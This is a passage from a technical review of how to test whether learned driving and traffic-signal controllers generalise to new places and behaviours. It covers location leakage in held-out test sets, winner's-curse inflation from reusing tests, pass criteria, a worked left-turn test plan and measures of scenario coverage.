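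This is much stronger than anything in the previous studies, and the real maps in nuPlan and Waymax were new to the controller. There are still several reasons not to read it as a solution to driving in unfamiliar places:

- The developers assigned the blame for the collisions themselves, although they did publish videos of all of them.
- The nuPlan and Waymax scenarios last 8–14 seconds and cover less than 100 metres.
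- The synthetic training maps appear to come from CARLA, so the roads in the CARLA benchmark may not have been new.
- The nuPlan score ignores red-light violations. A good score there, for Gigaflow or for CaRL, is no evidence that a controller obeys traffic signals.

A further limit is what the controller observes. *Pictura* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's road users act on exact information from the simulator that hardly any sensor on a car can supply. Nuplan and Waymax are somewhat more realistic, since their scenes come from real sensor data, with hidden objects and missing traffic-light states. The controller coped with these gaps, but it still received a clean list of road users and lanes that something else had to produce.

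Another widely quoted figure, more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, comes from simulated traffic made up of copies of the controller. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce driving conventions that work well but are alien to people. Two copies that both want to turn left might settle who goes first by a habit that no human driver shares. The habit would keep them from crashing into each other but could be dangerous at a real junction. The good results in Waymax and nuPlan are only partly reassuring, because many of the vehicles there follow a simple mathematical model instead of reacting as people do.

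Later work has extended the approach but has not settled how reliable it is. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's results with open software, for eventual driving in Tartu, Estonia. The resulting controllers performed worse than Gigaflow's. The project also made major changes to the training process, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that the method is not easy to reproduce. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) replaces exact positions with images as the controller's input, using a fast simulator that draws the scene from the car's point of view.

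### Preparing for a particular city

A developer entering a new city can first adapt the controller to it. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* that expanding to new cities remains slow and expensive, largely because developers first collect many recordings of local human driving. Their method replaces the recordings with self-play, using a map of the target city and some general information about it. Success rates and driving realism both improved substantially in the target city.

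Success on streets where the controller trained is useful, but it doesn't show that the controller would succeed in an unseen city. The same applies to *TerraTransfer* (2026), whose self-play stage used the nuPlan maps but none of the recorded traffic. Its nuPlan results can show that its controller learned to deal with human traffic without human examples, but not that it handles new road layouts.

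A company's announcement that its cars drive in a city "absent from training" may mean only that the training data included no recordings from that city. The cars may still have had a map of it, and engineers may have found and fixed problems during local testing. To assess the claim, a reader would need to know separately about maps, recordings and test drives, and how often a person had to take over.

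### Traffic signals

The problem is easier for signal controllers, because the junction stays the same and only the traffic changes. In the study published in March 2026, Kwesiga and colleagues trained one version of their controller on demand pattern A alone and another on patterns A, B and C. They then tested both on patterns D, E and F, which neither version had been trained on. They compared the results with those of a conventional actuated signal, which had an advantage because they re-optimised its timings for each test pattern.

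On the familiar pattern A, both versions produced 11–32% less delay than the actuated signal on all eight movements (a left turn and a straight-ahead movement from each direction). Broad training had practically no downside here, except that it took about 1,250 simulated hours to settle instead of fewer than 500.

Kwesiga and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a pattern is with a similarity index originally developed for comparing images. Subtracting the index from 1 gives a distance, which is 0 for identical patterns. The third column below shows the smallest of the published distances to A, B and C.

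| Test pattern | Distance from A | Distance from nearest of A, B and C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.22 | 0.21 | Both versions beat the actuated signal on most movements |
| F | 0.46 | 0.35 | The broad version is clearly better on the busiest movements |
| D | 0.60 | 0.35 | The narrow version loses to the actuated signal on eastbound traffic, and the broad one wins on most movements |

Kwesiga and colleagues conclude that varied training makes the controller robust even to very different demand. The third column suggests a more modest reading. Pattern D is very different from A, but much closer to B. The broad version was never tested on a pattern as far from its training as D was from the narrow version's. Varied training may have taught the controller a more general skill, or it may only have ensured that some training pattern was always close enough. Testing it on a pattern at distance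 0.6 from all three training patterns would help distinguish between these explanations.

Either way, the practical advice is to train on varied demand and check how far the traffic expected at the junction is from the nearest training pattern. All the patterns in the test kept total demand between half of the junction's capacity and slightly above it, so they did not include surges such as a crowd leaving a concert. The broad version also made drivers wait longer for the left turns in pattern D, which carried only 60 vehicles an hour, because it minimises total delay and so few drivers contribute little to the total. An improvement in average delay can therefore hide longer waits for some drivers.

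Moving a signal controller to another junction is harder. In the design used by Kwesiga and colleagues, the network has one input for every approach lane, so it can't run at a junction with a different number of lanes until someone changes the network and retrains it. The mixed-traffic controller from Colorado Springs could run at new junctions partly because its inputs described every junction in the same fixed format. That format doesn't guarantee that the controller will perform well at a new junction.

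### What the more robust controllers have in common

Controllers that carry over to new scenarios have usually been trained to recover from their own mistakes. Reinforcement learning provides this training, which is the most plausible reason CaRL tolerated disturbed steering so much better than the controllers trained by imitation did.

Learning by trial and error is not enough by itself. The controllers from Town 2 and the network that drove off the slip road also learned this way, and they failed almost completely in new places. They had practised in one town and at one junction, respectively, whereas CaRL had recordings from several cities, and Gigaflow had distorted maps and thousands of nearby road users with varied behaviour. The amount of practice also differed, from 4 million training steps for the network that failed at merging to 500 million samples for CaRL on nuPlan and over a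 trillion for Gigaflow. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time across the same set of tests, so it remains uncertain how much each contributes.

*DriveZero* (2026) suggests that self-play is not essential. It compares two versions of a controller, one trained among recorded and formula-driven vehicles and the other also trained with up to ten copies of itself. Their average results on six closed-loop tests were comparable, with no consistent advantage for self-play. Ten copies are far fewer than the 150 road users that Gigaflow can put on a map, so this doesn't rule out a benefit at a larger scale.

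Variety probably helps because it makes shortcuts fail during training. Jaeger and colleagues describe an example from an older CARLA controller, whose reward included a bonus for being stationary at a red light. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so the controller sometimes learned to wait through the green and collect the bonus for the next red. This habit would have earned less reward with different signal timings, and it would make no sense on a real street. PlanT 2.0's reliance on traffic cones is a similar shortcut, which training did not discourage because it worked at every roadworks site the controller trained on.

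Developers can also leave less for the controller to learn. A supplied path and a physical model of the car kept Rahmani and colleagues' vehicle on an unfamiliar road, and the rule that blocks conflicting greens works under any demand pattern. But hand-written parts have their own limits. PDM-Closed, for example, covered only half the distance that human drivers did in the new cities.

None of this shows what a robust controller does when the right action never came up in training. The seven models tested on the printed wall did not include CaRL or Gigaflow. Gigaflow represents every fixed obstacle as a stationary vehicle, so its controller might well stop at the wall if the perception software reported an obstacle rather than a continuing street.

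## Designing a held-out test set

A test set made entirely of new recordings can still cover streets that appear in the training data. Poh, Rösch and Stiller, in *Don't Test Where You Trained* (November 2026), measured this overlap in NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark of recorded drives in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. They found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. A driving model can therefore memorise where the road bends instead of inferring it from sensor data, which is a form of leakage.

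In each NAVSIM scene, the model gets sensor data from a single moment and outputs a fixed path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation, in which the other road users repeat their recorded movements, scores the path from 0 to 100.

Poh and colleagues re-divided the same recordings by assigning whole districts of each city to training, tuning or testing, so that only 0.2% of test scenes still lie within 4 metres of a training scene. All three sets include all four cities and the main kinds of manoeuvre. The researchers then trained each model twice, once on the original split and once on the new one.

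The obvious next step would be to score each version on its own test set. On that comparison, one model lost only 0.3 points, and a model without any sensors gained 2.3. But the two test sets contain different scenes, so a harder or easier set could hide the effect. Poh and colleagues therefore also compared both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on:

| Model | Trained on original split | Trained on separate districts | Loss |
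|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (cameras and lidar) | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser (cameras) | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR (cameras) | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

Ego-MLP receives only the car's own motion, so it can't recognise a place. Its 1.5-point drop therefore roughly indicates how much the other differences between the two training sets matter.

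The remaining loss comes from places that the original training drives had covered. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points at the 6,769 scenes where a training drive from the original split had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. At the other 1,172 scenes it lost 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error. The version trained on the original split also mapped road hidden from its sensors about as accurately as visible road. It could only have learned the hidden road from earlier drives.

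*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) studied online mapping, the task of drawing the lanes and road edges around a car from its current sensor data. Over 80% of test samples in nuScenes and over 40% in Argoverse 2, the two standard datasets, were less than 5 metres from a training sample. When the researchers separated the training and test locations, the best camera-based method's score on nuScenes fell from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100. They also trained a method on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the separated one, so the extra frames mostly helped it memorise the training locations.

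### The disagreement over Pittsburgh

A few months earlier, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, had come to the opposite conclusion about driving, judging that memorised locations were unlikely to be the main explanation for DrivoR's performance. When they removed Pittsburgh from its training data and tested it only on Pittsburgh scenes, its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. Its success rate in two towns in the CARLA simulator also rose, from 24% to 28%, when they removed those towns from its training.

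Poh and colleagues reply that Löwens and colleagues ran a different kind of test. That test used a newer version of NAVSIM, whose second stage shows the model computer-generated views from positions off the recorded path. Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser, using only recorded scenes. Both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities, while Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh.

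Poh and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with DrivoR, so this doesn't fully settle the matter. But the choice of model is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because DrivoR lost 9.1 points in the comparison by district at the Pittsburgh locations that a training drive had passed. The generated views may matter more, since remembering the path that human drivers took is probably less useful from a position those drivers never occupied. Poh and colleagues leave that open. Their evidence of memorisation is strong for recorded scenes, where the loss appeared with every combination of training seeds they tried, but it does not show how much remembering streets helps in a closed-loop test.

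### Fix the claim first

Overlap between training and test streets is sometimes acceptable. A robotaxi company that will only ever drive on streets it has already recorded can reasonably test on those streets, provided it uses new days and new traffic. The same test would be misleading as evidence that its cars can drive anywhere in the city. Developers should therefore write down the claim before they divide the data, specifying the places, conditions and manoeuvre it covers and what counts as success.

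The claim determines what to hold out. Each unit in the table supports a different one.

| Unit held out | Claim it can support | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Whole drives | The controller copes with new traffic on known streets | Road layout, season |
| A later time period | It still works next month | Most of the road layout |
| Junctions or districts | It copes with new places in known cities | Local driving habits, signs |
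| Cities | It copes with a new city | Often the sensors and the simulator |
| Scenario families | It copes with a kind of event it never practised | Possibly the streets |

When recordings are split into training and test sets, the smallest sensible unit is a whole drive. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) explains the independence of datasets, a term from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. One common violation is to put consecutive video frames into different sets. At ten frames a second, a randomly chosen test frame would usually have a nearly identical neighbour in the training set. Another violation is to take all the data from the same streets, weather and traffic.

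Holding out a single city gives a rather unreliable result, because the result depends heavily on which city it is. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a planner trained only on recordings from Boston had a collision rate of 0.01% in Boston and 0.10%, 0.45% and 0.51% in three districts of Singapore. A developer who tested in only one of those districts could have reported a tenfold or a fiftyfold increase, depending on the district.

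Rotating the held-out city reduces this problem. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) does this with the four cities in nuPlan, training on three and testing on the fourth in each round. In Singapore, the only one where traffic keeps left, the planner's path was still 5.6 metres to one side of the recorded one on average, more than the width of a lane, after extra training on the other three cities. Lilja and colleagues recommend averaging over such rounds, but it's better to publish the individual results as well, since an average can hide a complete failure in one city.

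A scenario family is harder to hold out than a place, because someone has to find every example and remove it from the training data. In real recordings, a pedestrian who turns back halfway across the street may have no label. The task is easier in a simulator. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a simulated copy of Parma, Italy, trains on a restricted set of urban scenes, and tests on categories of scenario left out of training.

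For a signal controller, which stays at its junction, the natural unit is a demand pattern or a period of days.

### Keep training, tuning and test data apart

Developers need at least three sets of scenarios. They fit the controller to the training set, compare versions and adjust settings on the tuning set (often called the validation or development set), and measure the final version on the test set.

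The tuning set needs the same separation as the test set. In the original NAVSIM split, 83.8% of the tuning scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. If developers use those scenes to choose between two versions, they may well choose the one that has memorised more of the training scenes. In online mapping, Lilja and colleagues found that training a method to estimate depth as an additional task, which had seemed to help on the original nuScenes split, brought no significant improvement when the locations were separate.

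Information about the test junctions can also leak through maps, local test drives, or a pretrained component that has processed recordings of those junctions. Researchers should state in their claim which of these the test allows.

### Give the score something to stand against

A 90% success rate at new junctions could be good or bad, depending on how hard the scenarios are. The most useful comparison is with a familiar scenario that differs from the new one in a single respect, as in Fail2Drive's paired routes. Testers can match each new junction with a training junction that has the same number of lanes and speed limit, and run identical traffic through both. The two junctions will still differ in other ways, but over many pairs these accidental differences should mostly cancel out.

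Testers also need a human or rule-based baseline on the same scenarios. On NAVSIM, human drivers score 94.8, DrivoR scores 93.7, and the rule-based PDM-Closed scores 89.1. DrivoR is only about one point below the human drivers, so the benchmark has little room left to measure further improvement. A human baseline can also reveal bad criteria, as it did when careful human drivers in German cities failed the original nuPlan thresholds.

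Löwens and colleagues provide a third kind of baseline, a controller with good information about the road but none about the current traffic. They replaced DrivoR's live camera images with stored information from earlier drives past the same spot. On NAVSIM, it still scored 91.1, higher than several leading models with working cameras.

This happens because the test gives the model the recorded car's speed and acceleration at the start of each scene, which often show that the human driver had already begun to brake. Continuing cautiously is then usually enough for the next four seconds. Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA, has much longer routes, and its cars start from a standstill. On that test, the success rate was 9.5% without live images and 30.5% with them.

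Löwens and colleagues point out that holding out new places would not have fixed this, because a controller can drive cautiously along an unfamiliar road without ever reacting to other road users. A test of left turns therefore needs scenarios that a controller will fail if it ignores other road users. Testers can check this by hiding the oncoming traffic from the controller and rerunning the test. Any scenario that the controller still passes doesn't test whether it yields to oncoming traffic.

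### Set pass criteria in advance

Developers who choose the criteria after seeing the results can nearly always find ones that make the controller look good. They can classify a near miss as "assertive driving", or dismiss a scenario with three failures as unrealistic. Writing the criteria down before testing removes most of this freedom.

Some criteria already exist. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, the Union's legal database, cover a turn across oncoming traffic. While the vehicle turns, the time an oncoming car needs to reach the crossing point must never fall below a threshold. The threshold assumes that the oncoming driver reacts in *ρ* = 1.5 seconds and brakes at no more than *β* = 3 m/s². At speed *v*, the driver can just stop in time if the car is

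*v*/(2*β*) + *ρ*

seconds away. For 30 mph (13.4 m/s), that comes to 3.7 seconds. The rules also require the vehicle to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, whatever manoeuvre it is carrying out, at vehicle speeds of up to 60 km/h. A tester who includes faster walkers has to set a criterion for them, because 5 km/h is only 1.4 m/s.

Sharp thresholds can exaggerate small differences. On one narrow Pittsburgh street, the models trained on separate districts planned a path a few decimetres further left than the others did. This put them just outside the drivable area, and their score dropped from 98 to 0. In the comparison by district, about half of DrivoR's total loss in score came from leaving the drivable area by less than half a metre. Testers should keep the threshold but also record how far the car went over it.

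### Score collisions apart from progress

A combined score can reward the wrong behaviour. CARLA's public leaderboard used to multiply the percentage of the route a car completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. Suppose the factor is 0.6 and a car commits one infraction in every quarter of the route. It scores 50 × 0.6² = 18 if it stops halfway, but only 100 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 13 if it finishes. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), controllers did benefit from stopping early.

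Version 2.1 of the leaderboard instead divides by 1 plus a weighted count of infractions. With a weight of 0.5 each, stopping halfway earns 25 and finishing earns 33. That removes the incentive to stop, but a reader still can't tell from a single number whether a car drove timidly or hit someone.

*PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes an alternative measure in Bench2Drive, the share of scenarios a controller solves correctly. This measure is easy to understand but treats every failure alike, so scraping a barrier counts the same as hitting a pedestrian. For the left turn, it is better to report collisions (with the impact speed), violations of right of way, and completed turns separately. A car that never turns would then have a perfect record on the first two and zero on the third.

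### Reuse inflates the score

Suppose developers have ten versions of a controller, all of which would succeed in exactly 80% of left turns in the long run. They test each on 200 scenarios. The measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. The best of ten such results lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so developers who report the best result can expect it to be roughly 84%. That figure is too high even if nobody has cheated and no test data has leaked.

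Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated it for SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks with 173 AI models on its leaderboard. The top score was 79.2%, and they estimate that 0.9 points of it were luck, which is more than the 0.8 points by which a typical new leader in 2025 had raised the record.

The inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test scenarios, so using 800 scenarios in the left-turn example would halve it to about 2 points. The inflation is also smaller when the versions succeed and fail on mostly the same scenarios, because ten such versions amount to fewer than ten independent attempts. A correlation of 0.75 between their results would also roughly halve the inflation.

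Outsiders usually can't make this correction, because they don't know how many versions the developers tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) recounts that Meta tested 27 variants of a language model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before one release and published the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimates by simulation that choosing the best of only ten variants adds about 100 points to the Chatbot Arena score. A driving team's score is inflated in the same way if the team tries many versions on its held-out junctions and reports only the best.

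Reuse does further damage when developers adjust the controller after each result, because the next score then partly measures the adjustment. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives formulas for how much data this costs. To measure *T* versions to within *ε* of their true rates, with a probability of at most *δ* that any measurement is further off, a test set needs at least

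ln(2*T*/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

independent scenarios, provided the developers fix all the versions in advance. For *ε* of 5 percentage points and *δ* of 5%, this is 738 scenarios for one version and 1,337 for twenty. The guarantee fails if the developers design each version after seeing the previous score. The simplest remedy is a fresh test set for every version, but that takes 20 × 1,337, or nearly 27,000 scenarios.

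*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes a way to reuse a test set many times. Developers get scores only through a piece of software. If a version does about equally well on training and test data, the software returns only the training score. If the two scores differ noticeably, it returns the test score with a little random noise. Developers learn so little about individual test items that they can safely test many more versions.

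Reusing a test set sometimes does little damage in practice. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) summarises work in which researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that thousands of papers had used. Scores fell on the new images, but the models that had done better on the old test generally did better on the new one too, and the researchers found little or no overfitting from reuse. This suggests that rankings can remain reliable despite reuse, but it is less reassuring for driving tests, because those image tests contain 10,000 images or more, whereas a driving study may hold out only three junctions.

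### Give the final set to someone else

Developers find it hard to leave a test set alone when a deadline is close and the data is on their own server. An independent party can keep the final set where developers can't access it, run the controller on it, and publish every result and the number of attempts. The EU rules already allow the approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, to run its own tests of any performance requirement.

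A sealed test set prevents developers from tuning to it, but Xu and colleagues point out that luck also affects private tests. If a company submits ten versions and the tester announces only the best score, that score is still too high, a problem known as the winner's curse. The company should therefore name one version before the test begins.

### A test plan for the left turn

The following plan applies these steps to the running example. The numbers are illustrative, and a developer testing a different claim would need different ones.

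The first claim is that the controller completes unprotected left turns with pedestrians on the crosswalk. The junctions have traffic lights and are new to the controller, but they are in four cities where it has trained. The claim covers only daylight, dry roads and oncoming traffic at 20–40 mph. A separate claim covers a fifth city.

The developers first list suitable junctions and group them by number of lanes and crosswalk length. An independent tester then assigns them at random within each group:

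| Set | Junctions | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 80 (20 per city) | Developers use them freely |
| Tuning | 16 (4 per city) | Developers compare versions here as often as they like |
| Sealed test | 24 (6 per city) | The tester uses them once per release |
| Reserve | 12 (3 per city) | They replace sealed junctions after disclosure |
| Fifth city | 12 | Sealed, with separate results |

No training or tuning drive may pass through a sealed or reserve junction from any direction, or come within 200 metres of one. Poh and colleagues found no reliable effect beyond 5 metres, but cameras have a much longer range and the wider margin has little downside. The controller may use an ordinary street map of the new junctions, but the published claim must include this detail.

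The plan also holds out two kinds of behaviour: an oncoming driver speeding up once the car has begun to turn, and a pedestrian turning back halfway across. The developers remove both from the training simulator and, as far as they can find them, from the recordings.

Next, the tester matches each of the 24 sealed junctions with a similar training junction and draws 20 concrete scenarios for the pair. Five contain only oncoming traffic, five only pedestrians, and ten both. The tester makes a copy of each with one change, the new behaviour. Each junction in the fifth city uses the 40 scenarios from one of these pairs. This gives 2,400 closed-loop tests:

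| | 24 familiar junctions | 24 new junctions | 12 junctions in the fifth city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar behaviour | 480 | 480 | 240 |
| New behaviour | 480 | 480 | 240 |

In the Michigan tests of Autoware, each scenario was run three times. Doing the same with 2,400 scenarios takes 7,200 runs, or 60 hours of simulated driving at half a minute per run.

The tester has to choose gaps that suit the pass criteria. A strict reading of the EU threshold requires an oncoming car at 30 mph to be 3.7 seconds away when the turning car clears its path. If the turning car needs four seconds to do that, it should start only when the gap is at least 7.7 seconds. Hardly any gaps in the earlier example's range of 2–8 seconds are that long, so a car that simply waited would pass almost every test. This plan therefore extends the range to 12 seconds.

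Before the first run, the tester publishes these criteria:

- **Collisions.** Any contact is a failure, and the tester records the impact speed.
- **Right of way.** The car must respect the EU threshold and stay off the crosswalk while a pedestrian is in its path or about to enter it. When the oncoming driver speeds up unexpectedly, only the collision criterion applies.
- **Progress.** When a gap of 10 seconds or more coincides with a clear crosswalk, the car must use it at least nine times out of ten.

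The tester runs three baselines on the same scenarios: a hand-written rule that waits for a fixed gap, a group of human drivers in a simulator (on a sample of perhaps 200 scenarios), and the controller with the oncoming traffic hidden. If neither the rule nor any human can avoid a collision in a scenario, the scenario may be impossible, and the tester reports it separately. If most of the human drivers break the right-of-way criterion, the criterion may be stricter than ordinary careful driving. The tester reports this too, but leaves the criterion unchanged for this release.

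This test layout can separate the effects of new junctions and new behaviour. Suppose the controller fails 10 of the 480 tests with familiar junctions and familiar behaviour, 14 when only the junction is new, 40 when only the behaviour is new, and 70 when both are. New junctions alone add 4 failures and new behaviour alone adds 30, but together they add 60. The developers would then have good reason to train the controller on unusual behaviour at many more junctions, which they would not have learned from an overall success rate.

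The margins of error for these counts should also account for scenarios that share a junction. Forty scenarios at one junction provide less information than forty at different junctions because they share a layout and blind spots. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for such groups can make the standard error more than three times as large, and recommends publishing the number of groups. Here the main sample size to report would be the 24 new junctions, rather than the 480 tests or 1,440 runs.

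After the test, the developers will want to see the failures, and withholding them would make the cars less safe. The tester can share the failures, move the junctions where they occurred to the tuning set, and replace those junctions from the reserve. With 12 junctions in reserve, this can happen only a few times before somebody has to survey new ones. If the developers retrain the controller on the disclosed junctions, the published score applies to the previous version, and the new version needs a separate test.

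## Measuring scenario coverage

The left-turn plan includes a driver who speeds up and a pedestrian who turns back because somebody thought of those behaviours. The plan may omit other kinds of traffic without anyone noticing. Developers usually look for such gaps by measuring scenario coverage, the share of a defined set of scenarios or parameter combinations that the tests include. The result depends heavily on who defined the set and how finely they divided it.

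### Where the catalogue comes from

Most developers work from a scenario catalogue, a list of the kinds of traffic situation their vehicle has to handle. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) explains that experts can derive these kinds by hand from requirements, traffic rules and safety analyses, or software can group similar stretches of recorded traffic. A list made by hand is easy to read but includes only the situations the experts thought of. Groups found by software may not match anything a person would recognise as a traffic situation.

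Crash and near-crash records are another source of scenario categories. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) takes its categories from SHRP2, a large American study that put recording equipment in people's cars. The list has 95 kinds of conflict, including eight in which a vehicle turns across another's path. All of them come from real driving by humans. A learned controller could cause a kind of crash that hardly appears in such records, for example by braking hard for a shadow.

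Experts sometimes overlook obvious dangers too. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, used a language model to list conditions that make pedestrians hard to detect, then reviewed the list and kept six, among them darkness, glare and people hidden by vehicles. The list also included interactions at crosswalks, which are central to the left turn, but Hüger dropped that category because the study's simple image measurements couldn't identify it reliably.

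### From ranges to tests

Testers turn each kind of scenario in the catalogue into a logical scenario, which sets a range for each parameter, and then make concrete scenarios by choosing values from those ranges. They can space the values evenly, draw them at random or concentrate on the ends of the ranges, where failures are often more likely.

The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of parameters. The earlier left-turn table had four parameters. Adding the number of oncoming lanes, the light, the rain, the pedestrian's direction, the type of vehicle waiting opposite and the seconds of green remaining makes ten. With five values each, they produce 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At half a minute per run, covering them all would take more than nine years of simulated driving for one logical scenario. With ten values each, there would be ten billion combinations.

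Amersbach and Winner (2019), in *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, consider it infeasible to test every combination or to prove safety by distance driven. They propose converting the required distance into an equivalent number of scenarios and comparing it with the number simulators can run. They also stress that everyone involved has to accept the coverage criterion.

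Pairwise testing is a common compromise. The tests must include every pair of values for every two parameters, but not every full combination. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so the tests must include 1,125 value pairs. One test includes 45 of them, so at least 25 tests are necessary. The true minimum is somewhat higher, because 25 tests can include every value pair for at most six such parameters.

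Pairwise testing can miss failures that need three conditions at once. Suppose the car hits someone only when the gap is short, the pedestrian walks slowly and a van opposite hides the lane behind it. A pairwise set will include any two of these conditions together, but perhaps never all three. Ten parameters with five values each have 15,000 three-value combinations, and 25 tests can include at most 3,000 of them. Covering them all takes at least 125 tests. Even then, if the testers use gaps of 2, 3.5, 5, 6.5 and 8 seconds, they will miss a fault that occurs only between 4 and 4.8 seconds.

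A test can also include a pair of values without really testing it. If the gap is so short that the car never starts to turn, the pedestrian's walking speed makes no difference. Hauer and colleagues describe a similar problem with lane changes. A test that exposes a fault in one version of the software may be useless for a more cautious version that never attempts the manoeuvre, so they recommend deriving new tests for each version.

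*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) starts with a test set that covers all combinations of a chosen number of parameters, includes the boundary values of each continuous parameter, and draws extra tests from high-risk regions. This is more sensible than pairwise testing alone, although it can still miss a narrow fault in the middle of a range.

### Counting categories and filling grids

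The simplest coverage measure counts examples in categories. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, combine categories such as "another car cuts in" with tags such as "truck nearby". If *N* is the number of recorded scenarios with a given category and tag, and the developers want *n* examples of each pairing, then

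coverage = sum of min(*n*, *N*) over all pairings / (*n* × number of pairings)

The minimum caps each pairing's count at the number of examples wanted, so a thousand examples of one pairing can't make up for having none of another. Suppose the left turn has three categories (oncoming traffic, pedestrians, or both) and four tags (day, night, dry, wet), and we want ten examples of each of the twelve pairings. If eleven pairings have at least ten examples and "both, at night" has none, coverage is 110/120, or 92%, even though the missing pairing is probably the most dangerous one.

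De Gelder and colleagues tried the measure on highD, a set of drone recordings covering more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways. With ten categories and 18 tags, coverage was 100% when the target was ten examples of each pairing. About 75% of the recorded time belonged to at least one scenario. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise that share to 100% without any new recordings. Very broad categories, such as "driving on a motorway", and false detections have the same effect.

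Labelling errors are also a practical problem. Yildiz and colleagues had 90,000 scenes from real autonomous vehicles. A person needs 10–15 minutes to label each one, so labelling them all by hand would take at least 15,000 hours. They trained a small network that labels a scene in about seven seconds. It found 72% of the conflicts involving a turning vehicle in the reference labels, and 21% of the ones it reported were wrong. A category with only a few labelled examples could therefore look covered when it contains no real ones.

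To measure coverage with a parameter grid, testers divide each parameter's range into intervals and calculate the share of intervals, or combinations of them, that the tests have reached. Coverage falls if they make the intervals narrower, and parameters they left out don't affect it. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) distinguishes exploring a given space in this way from finding all the critical scenarios in it, and from finding all the system's weaknesses. Even if testers found every critical case within the ranges of a logical scenario, others might remain outside them. For example, if the left-turn table stops at a walking speed of 2 m/s, it leaves out a running child.

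### Density, clusters and graphs

Developers can also use recorded traffic to measure coverage. Software estimates how often each combination of factors such as speed and gap occurs, and how uncertain that estimate is. When additional recordings hardly change the estimate, the developers have probably seen enough ordinary traffic. However, this measure never reaches 100%, so it has no natural stopping point. The usual error formula also averages over the whole range, so it gives little weight to the rare short gaps in which crashes are most likely.

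Such estimates also depend on the parameters an expert has chosen. So in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) let a neural network form the categories. They used 9,841 three-second stretches of highD, each with up to nine vehicles, and produced catalogues with 64, 128 and 253 categories. The stretches within a category were more alike with more categories, but the researchers found no reliable way to choose the right number.

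Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, point out that most coverage analyses consider one parameter at a time, or combinations of two or three. They turn each moment of traffic into a graph in which every road user is a point and lines connect those that follow, lead, drive beside or face each other. Software searches the graph for 18 standard patterns, such as a car with one vehicle ahead and another in the next lane. The method works with any number of road users.

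The 18 patterns covered 62% of the points in the graphs, so a good deal of the traffic fitted none of them. The comparison between datasets is more useful. Mühlenstädt and Bause examined 17,000 real scenes from six American cities, part of the Argoverse 2 dataset, and 2,050 scenes that they generated in CARLA:

| Pattern | Real scenes | CARLA scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead leaves the lane at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |
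| Oncoming traffic at an intersection, three vehicles | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| One vehicle follows another, nobody else near | 31.8% | 42.3% |

The simulated traffic was too simple at the places that matter most for the left turn. The numbers apply only to this traffic script, and a different one in the same simulator could give better coverage. The method also looks only at single moments, and its four relations describe who is ahead, beside or opposite rather than whose paths will cross. It could easily miss a pedestrian about to step in front of the turning car.

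Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a network to place similar graphs close together, to avoid relying on a fixed list of patterns. Developers can then look for real scenes that have no simulated scene nearby. They still have to decide how close is close enough, and the network may place two scenes near each other even though one is far more dangerous.

### Estimating what the catalogue lacks

All these measures compare the tests or recordings with something already known. Hauer and colleagues try to estimate whether the catalogue itself is missing kinds of scenario. They treat this as a coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many random stickers a collector must buy to complete an album.

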